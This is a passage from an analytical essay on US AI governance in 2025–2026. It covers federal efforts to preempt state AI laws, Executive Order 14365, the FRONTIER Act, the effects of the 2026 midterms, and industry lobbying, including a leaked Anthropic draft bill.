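In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Their main budget bill, which passed the House by one vote, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senators then tied the ban to federal money for internet access. States would have had to comply to get a share of $500 million in new funding, and those that took the money and broke the terms could have lost their part of a $42.5 billion programme.

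Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains why this would have put unequal pressure on the states. Montana's share of the larger programme equalled 22% of its state budget, and New York's 0.3%. The law professor Gabe Weil also noted that in many states the governor alone could have accepted the deal. A governor could therefore have bound the state for years after leaving office.

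The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, while Republicans controlled both houses and the presidency. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it. An attempt to put similar language in the annual defence bill also failed.

Trump then tried to achieve some of the same result by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, explains that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on grounds such as interfering with trade between states or conflicting with existing federal rules. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some internet funding to states that had them. But a state can keep enforcing its law until a court stops it.

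The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list was still stalled months later, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In a four-page framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework imposed no duties and displaced no state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

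Illinois still passed its law seven months after Trump's order. The federal campaign may have made some states more cautious, and it added to the pressure on Colorado, but by late November 2026 it had not produced a federal statute displacing state AI laws.

### One national rule or several

Supporters of a national rule argue that conflicting state requirements will take up too much of the time companies could spend competing with China. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). There is also a democratic argument for a national rule, because a developer usually sells the same model across the country, so California can in effect set rules for people in Texas who had no vote on them.

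The complaint that state laws conflict is fairly weak for frontier safety. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". California and New York can also let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. The complaint is stronger on subjects such as hiring, where state laws differ more.

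Opponents mainly object to removing state laws before Congress replaces them. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

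Having laws in several states also helps enforcement survive a change of leader. A federal statute would be harder to repeal than one state's law, but the president's appointees would probably decide how firmly to enforce it. With three state laws, one reluctant official cannot stop enforcement everywhere. Elections can still change who enforces state laws, and eleven new attorneys general take office across the country in January, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The earlier evidence on factories suggests that companies can behave differently after an election even when the law stays the same.

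The federal government can also weaken SB 53 without going to Congress, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A department that wanted fewer restrictions could try to write its terms into a contract, as the Pentagon did with "any lawful use". That would affect only the conflicting duties, but it gives the executive some influence over a state law it cannot repeal.

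The main attempt at a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early draft from June. The version they introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan instead proposed that the federal law set a minimum and let states keep more protective laws. The election may not have been her only reason, but it gave her party much more power over the final text.

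### What a Democratic Congress can do

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave Congress new majorities, which take over in January 2027, so the main effects have yet to come. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for the Democrats to 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still undecided.

With those numbers, the Democrats could investigate almost anything but could not make law alone. A Senate minority can filibuster most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need another 34 votes in the House and 12 in the Senate.

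Committees do not, however, need the president's consent to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, which legally compel people to testify or companies to hand over documents. WilmerHale expects questions about how companies test models before release and about the US testing centre's mission, staffing and independence. Officials may have to explain under oath why the centre stopped publishing its assessments. Democrats have also discussed a special House committee on AI with subpoena power, but IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, notes that members of existing committees may resist losing part of their role.

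Congress also controls spending. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Congress could give the testing centre more technical staff or restrict money for lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump can veto a spending bill, but doing so can leave his own agencies without money, so Democrats have more room to bargain than they would over an ordinary AI bill. A Democratic Senate can also reject nominees to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

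Several proposals are ready for the new Congress. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. Some Democrats want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, who called for a pause on advanced AI development as soon as the new Congress meets, according to MeriTalk.

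Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of the technology, and according to the National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major incident. The midterms therefore raise *p* in the earlier inequality (the effect of a company's conduct on the chance of a law), but perhaps not by much. Hearings may have a faster effect through *b*. If executives expect to explain a skipped test on television, running the test becomes more valuable to them even if no law requires it.

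Public opinion could weaken Republican resistance. The same National Law Review article cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote.

### What companies did before the election

The industry began preparing more than a year before the midterms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in 2025 that technology executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a political network to oppose AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed the network's main campaign group, Leading the Future. The White House already opposed strict regulation, so this spending suggests the donors still thought legislators could impose it.

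Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent a lot to defeat him, and he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash for his close result. Calvin opposes Leading the Future, so he had reason to say that its money backfired. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November.

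Leading the Future also presents itself as less hostile to state laws than its critics suggest. In an interview reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, co-founder Josh Vlasto cited the group's support for the RAISE Act. The group still wants one national framework, and its biggest disagreement with a rival AI campaign group is over whether federal rules should override state laws.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft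 would also have displaced some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

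The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market with a letter in June, which makes the court requirement easier to understand. A company that had been through this would want a judge to examine the evidence first, even if it sincerely supported regulation. The limits on state laws are harder to defend on those grounds, because no state had tried to suspend a model. Anthropic had not mentioned preemption in its advice to the White House in March 2025, so its position seems to have moved closer to its rivals' as the chance of a federal law grew, even though its chief executive had not changed.

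The campaign money and the draft bill show that companies expected legislators to matter, but not that they tested their models more carefully. Responses to a request from House Democrats could provide some evidence of that. According to the National Law Review, the party's committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety and misalignment incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. SB 53 allows 15 days and covers far fewer incidents. The request has no legal force while Democrats are in the minority, so a company that complies before January does so voluntarily, though possibly with later subpoenas in mind.
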